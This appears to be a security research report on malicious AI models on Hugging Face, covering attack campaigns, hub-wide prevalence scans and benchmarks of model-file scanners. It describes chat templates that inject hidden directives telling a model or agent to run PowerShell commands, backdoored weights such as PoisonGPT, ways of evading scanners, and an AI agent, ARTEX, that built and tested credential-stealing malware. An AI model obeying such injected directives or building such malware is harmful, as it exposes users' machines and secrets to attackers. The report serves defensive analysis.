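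The loader.py script first printed output from a fake training run. It then called a function whose name suggested a file integrity check, but the function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command without touching the repository, so even a thorough scan of the hub's files would have found only the code that fetched it.

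On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that collects secrets and sends them to the attacker. It took saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and treat all browser sessions as compromised, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second login step.

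Hugging Face had removed the repository by the following morning. Its counters had reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, anthfu, with nearly the same script, which fetched commands from the same address. All six dated from 24 April, so the attacker had been using the hub for almost two weeks when HiddenLayer issued its warning.

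### The fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported a campaign on Hugging Face that earned its operator money. The company's researchers found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, in two waves that began in September, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

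The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an older model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Engineers often load a tiny model to check that a server works before loading a large one. The attacker targeted people who use programs such as Xinference and GPUStack to run servers with graphics cards.

The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no real model. If the user had set the remote code flag, a script installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and deleted any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later variant could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many companies run models, and take over the host server.

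Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared a few days later. An attacker whose account is removed can quickly register another and upload the same files, unless the hub recognises them. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the campaign's total of just over 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners had raised no alarm because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny by the time of publication, but a copy under another account was still available.

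Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. Its researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

### Mir2k and timdedid, November 2026

On 27 November, Düzgün reported five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face, found by scanning the whole hub the day before. They came from two accounts with no known connection, Mir2k and timdedid. The dates below come from Düzgün's findings and later checks in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) and *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

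| Date in November | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | timdedid uploads three models with poisoned chat templates |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with a hidden trojan and clean templates |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes; all five models are online, with 2,428 downloads |
| 28 | Hugging Face has disabled all five; a last count gives 2,807 downloads |
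| 29 | A copy of a timdedid model is still available on Ollama's site |

Mir2k's models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Both files had a Windows program after the model's data. In one, the attacker added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, the attacker compressed the program to remove the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise Windows software.

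The new templates of 26 November added a hidden message in French instructing the model to begin every answer with one line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. If a user pasted this line into a PowerShell window, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The first version of the line looked for the file in a fixed download folder. The second searched the user's whole profile and took the largest GGUF file it found, so it would presumably have failed if the user had a larger one there.

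Düzgün calls the program "ollie". It steals passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, but cannot read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, takes pictures through the webcam and mines Monero when the machine is idle. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes. The program marks its own process as critical to the system, so ending it crashes Windows.

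The templates were armed only after upload, so anyone who inspected them between 22 and 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A company that copied a model then and kept that version would have the trojan on its disks but not the instruction that starts it. A mirror that updated automatically from the hub would have fetched the armed version. Hubs can guard against this by rescanning a repository after every change, but a change to a template alone may look too minor to trigger a close review.

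The three timdedid models were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, although one of them had "qwen3.8" in its name. Their template checked the user's latest message for the words "What is". If they appeared, it inserted a fake system directive telling an agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

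With such a common trigger, almost any long conversation would set off the attack. The common trigger would also make the attack easier to discover, since a tester could see the directive by asking one ordinary question and reading the full text sent to the model. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to run commands. In the experiments by Fogel and colleagues, smaller models usually followed hidden instructions less reliably, so a model of this size may often have failed to follow the directive.

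The copy on Ollama's site had 173 downloads on 29 November. Without downloading it, Cornelißen compared the fingerprint of its model file with the one Düzgün had published, and they matched. Hugging Face had withdrawn the model, but the copy remained on Ollama, even though anyone could have made the same comparison automatically.

### A credential stealer built by an AI agent

On 24 November, before Mir2k's models received their new templates, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a credential-stealing program named like a language model. JFrog published an analysis dated the same day, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises in detail.

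The program could start in several ways. The settings file pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run if the user had set the remote code flag. Two pickle files held the same code. The chat template contained code meant to escape its restricted engine and reach the operating system. Recent versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and Hugging Face's transformers library blocks the template's escape, so the remote code flag was probably the attacker's best route. Servers that render templates with an unrestricted engine were also at risk.

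Once running, the program collected the passwords and keys that companies commonly pass to software on their servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access token in its code. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar addresses would see only its server connecting to a site it already used for downloads. One remedy is to let such servers download from the hub but block them from uploading to it.

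Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had produced it, in what JFrog took to be a test. It stole that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks, and published them on the hub. From these secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, an offensive hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. The leak also showed that ARTEX was operating a phishing server. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

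The account next uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a loader handled them. It then changed its name and, five hours after the first upload, published mistral-7b-utterance. This repository had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code looked for folders and database settings that seemed specific to one model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim.

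Earlier that month, the security company Check Point had described how criminals use ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates (Ofonagoro, 2026, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*). In the Hugging Face case, the agent clumsily published the operator's keys, which a careful human would probably not have done. But it produced a second version that drew no warning within five hours. If agents can do this routinely, attackers will be able to replace malicious models about as fast as hubs remove them.

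### Impersonation and false popularity

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account and a repository. Only the account shows who published the model, so anyone can put a famous model's name after their own. One of the anthfu repositories was named DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek had nothing to do with it. Mir2k reserved names in advance. Of the 14 repositories it created on 22 November, 12 were empty and named after models people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B. If the real model had come out, people searching for a version to run at home might have found Mir2k's repository among the first results.

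All five of the November GGUF models were labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had supposedly removed the safety training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. Most are presumably labeled accurately. But the original developer rarely publishes such a version, so a user who wants one usually has to trust a stranger and can't follow the common advice to download only from the developer's own account.

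The fake OpenAI repository relied on apparent popularity as well as a familiar name. HiddenLayer considered its figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. A genuine audience would be unlikely to have 98% of its names in these two patterns, though some real people do choose them. Some of the same accounts also followed anthfu.

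The download rate looks equally odd. The repository averaged at least 13,500 downloads an hour over less than 18 hours, more than three times the average for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, one of the hub's most popular models. A script can produce such a rate by requesting the same file repeatedly.

Inflated numbers can still lead to real infections, because Hugging Face ranks repositories by recent activity. The false activity put this one at the top of the trending list. In STPA terms, the harmful control action was that the hub listed the repository prominently, based on feedback the attacker controlled. A hub could reduce this risk by giving new accounts little weight in the ranking, or by having a person check each new entry near the top.

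### Backdoored weights

None of the malicious uploads described above is known to have contained backdoored weights, and several had no weights. In each case, the malicious content was found in code, in a template or in bytes after the model's data.

The best-known upload of harmful weights was a research demonstration. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), the French company Mithril Security described how it edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to output "Yuri Gagarin" when asked who first set foot on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h" so that a hurried user might mistake it for the original. Mithril changed one fact and announced what it had done, so the experiment showed that such an upload was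 possible but not that criminals were making them.

We can't tell from the case reports whether criminals are putting backdoors in model weights, because the researchers looked for suspicious code, text and file structure, and a backdoor in the weights needs none of these. Düzgün's tool for cleaning GGUF files, for example, removes the extra bytes but leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). That is reassuring about one incident, but it doesn't cover models that were already harmful when their owners uploaded them.

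A backdoor in a model's weights would also be harder to prove than malicious code. A reverse shell contains the address it connects to, which is strong evidence of its purpose. To confirm a hostile backdoor, a researcher would have to find the trigger and then show that someone had planted it on purpose, since flawed training data also causes strange behaviour.

Attackers may have had little reason to backdoor models. They can profit immediately from a stolen password or a running cryptominer, but they profit from a backdoored fraud filter only if the right company deploys it, keeps using it and lets them send it messages. Such a backdoor would suit a patient attacker with a particular target, who would also have the most reason to stay unnoticed.

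### Downloads, victims and undiscovered attacks

The headline of Düzgün's post refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as the post's text explains and Cornelißen points out. One person may download a file several times, and researchers and automated mirrors add to the count. Many downloads of Mir2k's models also came before the attack was ready, and even afterwards it only worked if the user pasted a strange command into PowerShell.

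Direct evidence of victims is scarce. The fake Qwen2 campaign is the clearest case, because of the money in the attacker's wallet and the nine mining machines. HiddenLayer published no count of infected machines for the fake OpenAI repository, which had almost nine times as many recorded downloads as qwen2-tiny.

Most of those who found the malicious models sell security products. JFrog, ReversingLabs, Rapid7, HiddenLayer and Pluto Security all gain customers when people worry about such models, and Mithril was developing a tool to prove where a model came from. This gives them a reason to publicise large numbers and to describe a crude test as an attack. There is less reason to doubt their technical findings, because they usually publish file fingerprints and server addresses that others can check. JFrog has a further interest because Hugging Face uses its scanner, which was one of those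 that missed the fake Qwen2 models.

The reports also do not show how common malicious models are. Attackers use Hugging Face in ways that involve no model, and news accounts can fail to make the distinction. In April 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, JFrog, 2026) described a criminal who stored stolen data in private datasets on the hub. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that in December attackers were promoting fake game cheats through 3,501 Spaces, which are small web applications on Hugging Face. Counting these as malicious models would make the total many times larger.

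Other malicious models may never be described in a blog post, for instance if the hub's own staff find and delete them. Some attackers in the known cases were also unusually careless or conspicuous. Forgotten backup files led Pluto to the campaign it reported, the ARTEX agent published its own keys, and the fake OpenAI repository topped a public ranking. An attacker who sent a link to a single engineer and made no such mistakes would be much less likely to appear in any report.

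## Scans of whole hubs: how many models are malicious

To estimate how common malicious models are, researchers have to check many models in the same way and count both the malicious ones and the total. Several groups have done this for Hugging Face. Their results range from about one malicious model in 900 to one in 650,000, mostly because they looked for different things and defined "malicious" differently.

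### Scans that read the files

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) scanned a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy held 705,991 public models in July 2024. Their tool, MalHug, first searches pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files for functions that could do harm, such as those that run commands. For pickle and Keras files, it then recovers the suspicious code as readable text, without running it, and traces how data moves through it. For example, code that reads the machine's settings and passes them to a network function may be stealing them. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand.

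The later steps removed many false alarms. The first search of model files found 3,775 uses of getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, but none were malicious. Zhao and colleagues ended up with 91 malicious models, of which 76 were pickle-type files and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The 91 include researchers' proofs of concept, which did no direct harm. Ten came from one account, star23, which labelled its models "for research use", although they opened reverse shells to real servers.

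Düzgün also read files without running them. The scan of 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found the five Mir2k and timdedid models.

### Scans that run the models

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated environment and recorded the system calls each one made. Their tool flagged 86 files for actions such as opening a network connection or starting a program. Of these, 72 (84%) were false alarms. Those files opened a connection from the machine to itself and immediately closed it, probably to test the network software.

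The other 14 counted as malicious because they did something potentially dangerous without the user's knowledge. Nine opened reverse shells, three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!". The nine reverse shells used the same code, which is nearly identical to the code that Zhao and colleagues published from a star23 model, so the two studies may have counted some of the same uploads.

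Casey and colleagues examined 383 random models by hand to see whether their tool had missed anything, and found no malicious ones. This sample was too small to rule out a low rate of malicious models. If one model in 1,000 were malicious, a sample of 383 would still contain none about two times in three.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes a tool that has a list of what each framework normally does while loading a model and flags anything else, so it doesn't rely on descriptions of known attacks. The tool checked 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 and flagged 23. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They had left out about 12% of the files they collected because these needed extra software to run.

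Ali and Case (2026) went further in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* and gave each model an input after loading it. Their tool, ModelShield, compares the model's requests to the operating system with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It does not flag a model for opening a sensitive file unless a harmful step follows, such as sending the contents to another machine.

Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They recorded that 19 of the 41 acted when the model was used, so a scan that only loaded the files could have missed many of those 19.

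### What the 41 models were

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 models as real-world malware. Most of the others appear to be tests of whether a scanner would miss a harmful file. In their published list, 33 of the 41 model names contain "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution). Three accounts uploaded 19 of the models, and 35 models had no downloads when ModelShield found them. One of the 41 only ran a command that creates an empty file or updates a file's date.

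However, names are an unreliable guide to intent, because both pieces of real-world malware had "test" in theirs. One was LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, the reverse shell that stayed online for three days in March. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* notes that a simple file-size check would have caught it. An attacker could defeat that check by padding the file, but this one didn't.

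The reverse-shell model had 108 downloads. The most downloaded of the 41 models, joblib-scanner-bypass-poc, had 192, though few people would have wanted to use it. Many downloads of both may well have been automated.

The other real-world sample, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, posed as a small add-on for fine-tuning. When loaded, it collected the machine's user list and environment variables, which often include passwords, and sent data to outside servers. Hugging Face had already marked it as unsafe when Ali (2026) reported it on 5 May in *Malicious ML Model Report*, but anyone could still download it. According to Ali and Case, it and 28 others of the 41 were still on the hub in September.

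At the time of the scan, Hugging Face's scanner had fully flagged only six of the 41 and had flagged some of the files in a seventh.

Ali and Case found no malicious models on ModelScope or Kaggle. Their only explanation is that attackers and security researchers target Hugging Face most. At Hugging Face's rate, there would be about 12 malicious models among the 30,000 on ModelScope and four among the 10,000 on Kaggle. But most of the 41 on Hugging Face were tests, and many of their names include ModelScan or PickleScan, tools that Hugging Face uses, so their makers had an obvious reason to upload them there.

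Finding no real-world malware on the other two hubs is unsurprising. At a rate of two cases per 105,000 models, 40,000 models would contain 0.8 cases on average, and a scan would find none nearly half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that criminals avoid ModelScope, where the fake Qwen2 campaign later had accounts.

ModelShield also missed some malicious models. Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models, and these flagged 565 in total. Only eight of those proved to be malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their harmful code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing else.

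### Rates per 100,000 models

The table gives each count as a rate per 100,000 models or files scanned. It includes a second ModelShield scan of Hugging Face, which ran until 19 August 2026.

| Scan | What it covered | What counted as malicious | Found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 model files | Any hidden dangerous operation, even listing a folder | 14 | 108 |
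| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models, July 2024 | Malicious code, including proofs of concept | 91 | 13 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files, updated in 2025 | Harmful actions during loading | 23 | 29 |
| Ali and Case, first scan | 105,000 new uploads to Hugging Face | Harmful actions during loading or use | 41 | 39 |
| The same, real-world malware only | | | 2 | 1.9 |
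| Ali and Case, second scan | 224,164 models on Hugging Face | Harmful actions during loading or use | 105 | 47 |
| The same, real-world malware only | | | 2 | 0.9 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories, November 2026 | Poisoned templates and hidden programs | 5 | 0.15 |

The definition of "malicious" affects the rate most. In ModelShield's first scan, counting only real-world malware cuts the rate from 39 to 1.9 per 100,000 models. A looser definition can make it much higher. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1,300 per 100,000.

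Even that figure may be based on the wrong total. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes Protect AI's database as containing four million scans of 1.4 million repositories in April 2025. If The Next Web's figure of four million also counted scans, the rate would be about 3,700 per 100,000 repositories. Neither rate shows how many models are malicious, because the database flags files with features that could be dangerous. The flagged models include one that Hugging Face provides for testing software.

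The rate also depends on the total used in the other scans. Zhao and colleagues' scan included 133,058 empty repositories, and excluding them raises the rate from 13 to 16 per 100,000. For pickle-type files alone, the rate is 76 in about 363,000, or 21 per 100,000.

Düzgün's rate is the most diluted, because all five models were GGUF files but the total includes every repository on the hub. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* puts the number of public GGUF files in the hundreds of thousands, while Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million on Hugging Face alone. A repository often holds several versions of one model, so far fewer than 3.27 million repositories could have contained GGUF files. If one in ten did, the rate would be 1.5 per 100,000 instead of 0.15.

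A scan of everything on a hub can also miss malicious models that a scan of new uploads would catch, because harmful models tend to disappear. The average number online equals the number uploaded per day multiplied by the number of days each stays up. Suppose criminals upload 12 malicious models a year and each lasts five days. On average, 12 × 5 / 365, or 0.16, are online, so a scan on any one day would usually find none. If researchers upload 300 test files a year and leave each up for a year, the same scan would find about 300. The malicious files found in a full scan can therefore be almost all tests, even when real attacks happen every month.

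Scanning new uploads reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. ModelShield found its 41 models between six hours and 23 days after upload, and would have missed any that the hub removed sooner. The fake OpenAI repository, for example, lasted less than a day.

Each scan also missed kinds of attack it wasn't designed to find. The six anthfu repositories that The Hacker News lists all dated from ModelShield's scanning period, but none appears by name among its 41. Their harmful code was in a script for the user to run, whereas ModelShield runs the model files. Düzgün's five include none of the 29 models from ModelShield's list that were still online in September. Unless Hugging Face had since removed all 29, the hub had many more than five malicious models by the broader definition.

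The two ModelShield scans give the most useful estimate of real-world malware in model files, because they used one tool on recent uploads and separated attacks from tests. Together they found four cases in 329,164 models, or 1.2 per 100,000. At about 2,500 new models a day, that would be roughly one a month. With only four cases, the true average could easily be anywhere from one a fortnight to one every four months. The estimate leaves out attacks through chat templates and separate scripts. Real attacks also often arrive in batches. The fake Qwen2 campaign alone produced 31 repositories in the autumn, after these scans ended.

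### Whether malicious uploads are rising

Zhao and colleagues found a "fluctuating but generally increasing trend" in malicious uploads from 2022 to 2024, peaking in the first half of 2024. But the hub was growing quickly, so the number would have risen even if the share of uploads that were malicious had stayed the same. Older malicious models had also had more time to disappear from the hub before the scan, which could have lowered the counts for earlier years.

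According to SiliconANGLE (2025), JFrog found a larger rise, with malicious models increasing 6.5-fold in 2024. New Hugging Face uploads grew roughly fourfold that year, according to JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026). The number of malicious models per new upload therefore rose by about 60% (6.5 / 4 ≈ 1.6). Better detection could explain part of that increase.

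JFrog's 2026 report counts 495 malicious models with working payloads and 1.4 million new uploads in 2025. If all 495 were uploaded that year, the rate was about 35 per 100,000, close to the 39 in ModelShield's first scan. This agreement may be a coincidence, since JFrog and ModelShield use different methods and definitions.

ModelShield's two scans allow a fairer comparison. The overall rate rose from 39 to 47, while the rate of real-world malware fell from 1.9 to 0.9. Both changes could be due to chance. A single account had uploaded nine of the first 41 models, so one tester uploading many models could produce a difference as large as the overall rise.

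The number of malicious uploads has therefore probably grown with the hub, but these scans do not show a fast rise in the rate up to August 2026. They cannot show whether that autumn's campaigns started such a rise. Companies' exposure may be growing even if the rate is not, because they are downloading more models. The number of Hugging Face files stored on JFrog's cloud platform rose from 12,750 to 43,823 in 2025.

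### How a low rate can still mean many downloads

At the rate found in the two ModelShield scans, a company that loaded 1,000 randomly chosen models would have about a 1.2% chance of loading real-world malware. But people choose models from search results, rankings and links, all of which attackers try to influence.

The 41 models that ModelShield found had 424 downloads in total at the time. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository had 28,412, or 67 times as many. The fake OpenAI repository listed even more, though HiddenLayer thought that count was inflated. On a hub of three million models, counting that one repository would raise the rate of malicious models by only 0.03 per 100,000.

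Nguyen and colleagues found similarly uneven use among 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged. Only 22% appeared in any public code they found on GitHub. But one of them, a model that classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications on Hugging Face, and others had fine-tuned it into 24 more models.

They also analysed how 817 projects used the flagged models, and found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model came from or made it safe. Many projects just passed the model's name to a function that downloads or loads it. If an attacker replaced the files of a model as widely used as the text classifier, a scan would count only one more malicious model, but hundreds of projects could download it automatically.

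## Tests of malware scanners on labelled model files

Researchers test a scanner by running it on files already labelled malicious or benign. They count the malicious files it passes (misses) and the benign files it flags (false alarms).

### What Hugging Face scans and what users see

Hugging Face runs every file in a repository through ClamAV each time someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced in 2025 that the program can now detect dangerous code in common model files such as .pt and .pkl. Hugging Face's older guide to pickle files, which warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, is therefore out of date.

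The hub also runs PickleScan, which lists the functions a pickle file imports, and scanners from two security companies. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. Code inside a weights file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). Since October 2025 the hub has shown results from the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal, with a link to the full public report (VirusTotal, 2025).

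The file list of a Hugging Face repository has badges that show whether each file passed the malware scan. Each pickle file also has a list of its imports, with the suspicious ones highlighted. One unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository, and the warning disappears if the owner deletes the file. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed, and the user can't tell which. Hugging Face describes its pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

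Qin and colleagues collected 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in them. The hub labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685.

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Malware is least likely in popular repositories, so the label may still be right elsewhere. But for a developer who used only popular models, every "unsafe" label would have been a false alarm, and about a third of the labelled files would have been marked "caution".

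### Three ways to scan a model file

The scanners that need the least computation compare a file's imports with a list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, flags everything that isn't on a list of permitted functions. Its default list contains little beyond basic Python types, so it flags almost every real model. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. These tools read a file's instructions without running them and usually finish within a few seconds.

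A scanner that only checks function names against a list has to flag every use of a function or none, even though the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For example, YOLO models use Python's getattr function to rebuild the part of the network that detects objects, but an attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands.

A scanner can avoid this problem by tracing what a file would do, without actually doing it. DITTO, the tool that Qin and colleagues built, works in four steps:

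1. PyTorch, or whichever framework the model needs, opens the file as usual. DITTO therefore receives the same pickle instructions that a user's machine would run.
2. DITTO carries out routine instructions, such as building a list. It replaces each risky import or call with a placeholder that records what would have happened and which earlier steps it depended on.
3. It discards the steps that have no bearing on the risky ones. This cuts the average trace from 2,995 steps to 404.
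4. A language model reads what remains and judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

DITTO cut the trace of one malicious file from 258 steps to two. One step imported eval, a function that runs text as Python code, and the other called it on text in the file.

The third design runs the model in isolation and records its system calls (requests to the operating system). Loading a model produces thousands of these, mostly from the framework, so ModelShield, by Ali and Case, wraps the framework's loading functions to identify the calls the model caused, even when the model starts other programs. It then looks for harmful sequences. A reverse shell, for example, opens a connection to an outside machine, redirects the program's input and output to it, and starts a command shell. To recognise theft, ModelShield also compares the number of bytes read from a file with the number sent over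 the network, allowing for encodings that make data longer.

This takes a median of 12 seconds per model, not counting the download. One copy of ModelShield could process about 4,856 models a day, enough to keep up with new models on Hugging Face. Scanning the three million already there would take it almost two years, so a hub would need many copies to finish sooner. Running a model also reveals only what it does during the test. A payload that waits for a later date or runs only on Windows would do nothing during a test on ModelShield's Linux system.

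### Results on the PickleBall files

Several groups have tested scanners on the same 336 pickle files, which Kellas and colleagues assembled to test PickleBall, their restricted loader. The 252 benign files came from Hugging Face. The researchers reviewed 400 popular models to find 16 suitable software libraries, then collected models that were made with those libraries and had at least 100 downloads a month. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where earlier scanners had found them, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners.

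The table gives the results for seven tools. Those for ModelTracer come from Kellas and colleagues, and the rest from Ali and Case.

| Tool | Method | Misses, of 84 malicious files | False alarms, of 252 benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted lists | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and checks for known flaws | 2 | 91 |
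| Fickling | Permitted list | 82 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and watches for four system calls | 40 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Runs the file and compares it with normal models | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the file and looks for harmful sequences | 37 | 0 |

DynaHug missed no malicious files because it flagged all 336 files. It had been trained on text-generation models, so it classified everything else as abnormal. The 16 false alarms from ModelScan and PickleScan were all due to `getattr`. ModelTracer, the tool from Casey and colleagues' hub scan, missed so many files partly because it ignores file reads and writes.

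The PickleBall benchmark favours ModelScan and PickleScan because most of its malicious files were included after an earlier scanner recognised them, so attacks that those scanners missed are largely absent. ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious PickleBall files but only 12 of the 41 (29%) that ModelShield found on Hugging Face in spring 2026. PickleScan caught 94% of the PickleBall files and 56% of the newer ones. Many of the 41 were written to get past these tools, which makes them a harsh test, though a real attacker can also try a file on free scanners before uploading it.

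Published evasion techniques can defeat list-based scanners. Ali and Case tried four such scanners, and none caught all 29 variants in their test. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a malicious test file that went undetected on Hugging Face.

### Whether a harmless test counts as malicious

ModelShield's 37 misses look terrible for a tool that is meant to catch what others overlook. Ali and Case went through them one by one:

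| Why ModelShield raised no alarm | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload ran but did nothing harmful | 23 |
| The test machine lacked a software package that the payload needed | 5 |
| The payload needed Windows | 4 |
| The payload was broken or referred to a missing file | 4 |
| The file had no payload and its label was wrong | 1 |

Of the 23 harmless payloads, 16 only printed a message and four wrote a small file with a name like "p0wn3d.txt". People made these payloads to show that a pickle file can run code.

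Of the 84 files, 56 had payloads that could do harm on a suitable machine. ModelShield caught 47 of these (84%), and it caught five more after Ali and Case installed the missing packages, bringing the total to 52 (93%). The four it still missed are the Windows payloads. The 47 files it caught at first are 56% of all 84.

The same change makes the list-based scanners look worse. PickleScan flagged 79 of the 84 files. If only 56 of the 84 are malicious, at least 23 of those alerts become false alarms, and PickleScan's total number of false alarms rises from 16 to at least 39.

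A hub has good reason to use the broader definition. A genuine weights file doesn't need to display a message saying that someone has been hacked, so the hub loses nothing by flagging files that display one.

 

A false alarm about getattr does more harm, because benign models need that function. Researchers counting real attacks have good reason to use the narrower definition.

The narrower definition is also hard to apply consistently. Ali and Case had a language model review 10,000 files that ModelShield had passed. The language model found one that ran a system command to create an empty file or update a file's date. Ali and Case confirmed the file as malicious and added a new pattern for it. But a payload that writes "p0wn3d.txt" directly from Python counts as harmless in their analysis, although it does about as much damage.

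### DITTO's results

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published a larger benchmark of 1,051 pickle-based files, 959 benign and 92 malicious. It includes the PickleBall files, with the wrong label corrected, and nine files that use evasion techniques. The rest are benign files from their survey of popular repositories. They ran DITTO on the whole set three times. DITTO detected every malicious file and raised an average of seven false alarms per run, or 0.7% of the benign files.

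The list-based scanners did worse. In an earlier part of the study, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 benign files, or 25.1%. On the full benchmark it flagged 28.7% of the benign files it could read, and Fickling flagged 99.5%. ModelScan flagged only 4.9%, but it could not read a fifth of the files and passed seven malicious ones.

These figures don't fit well with those from Ali and Case. PickleScan's 28.7% false-alarm rate means about 272 false alarms. Subtracting the 177 leaves about 95 among PickleBall's benign files, but Ali and Case counted only 16 there. The likely reason is that the studies treated PickleScan's middle category, for functions on neither of its lists, differently. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted those warnings as alarms, while Ali and Case seem to have counted only functions on the forbidden list. That would also explain why PickleScan missed five malicious files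 in one study and none in the other.

The gap is even larger for Fickling, which caught two of PickleBall's malicious files in one study and, by the same kind of subtraction, all but one in the other. Ali and Case report that Fickling crashed on some files and could not parse PyTorch's archives, so the gap probably has more to do with how each team ran the tool than with its design.

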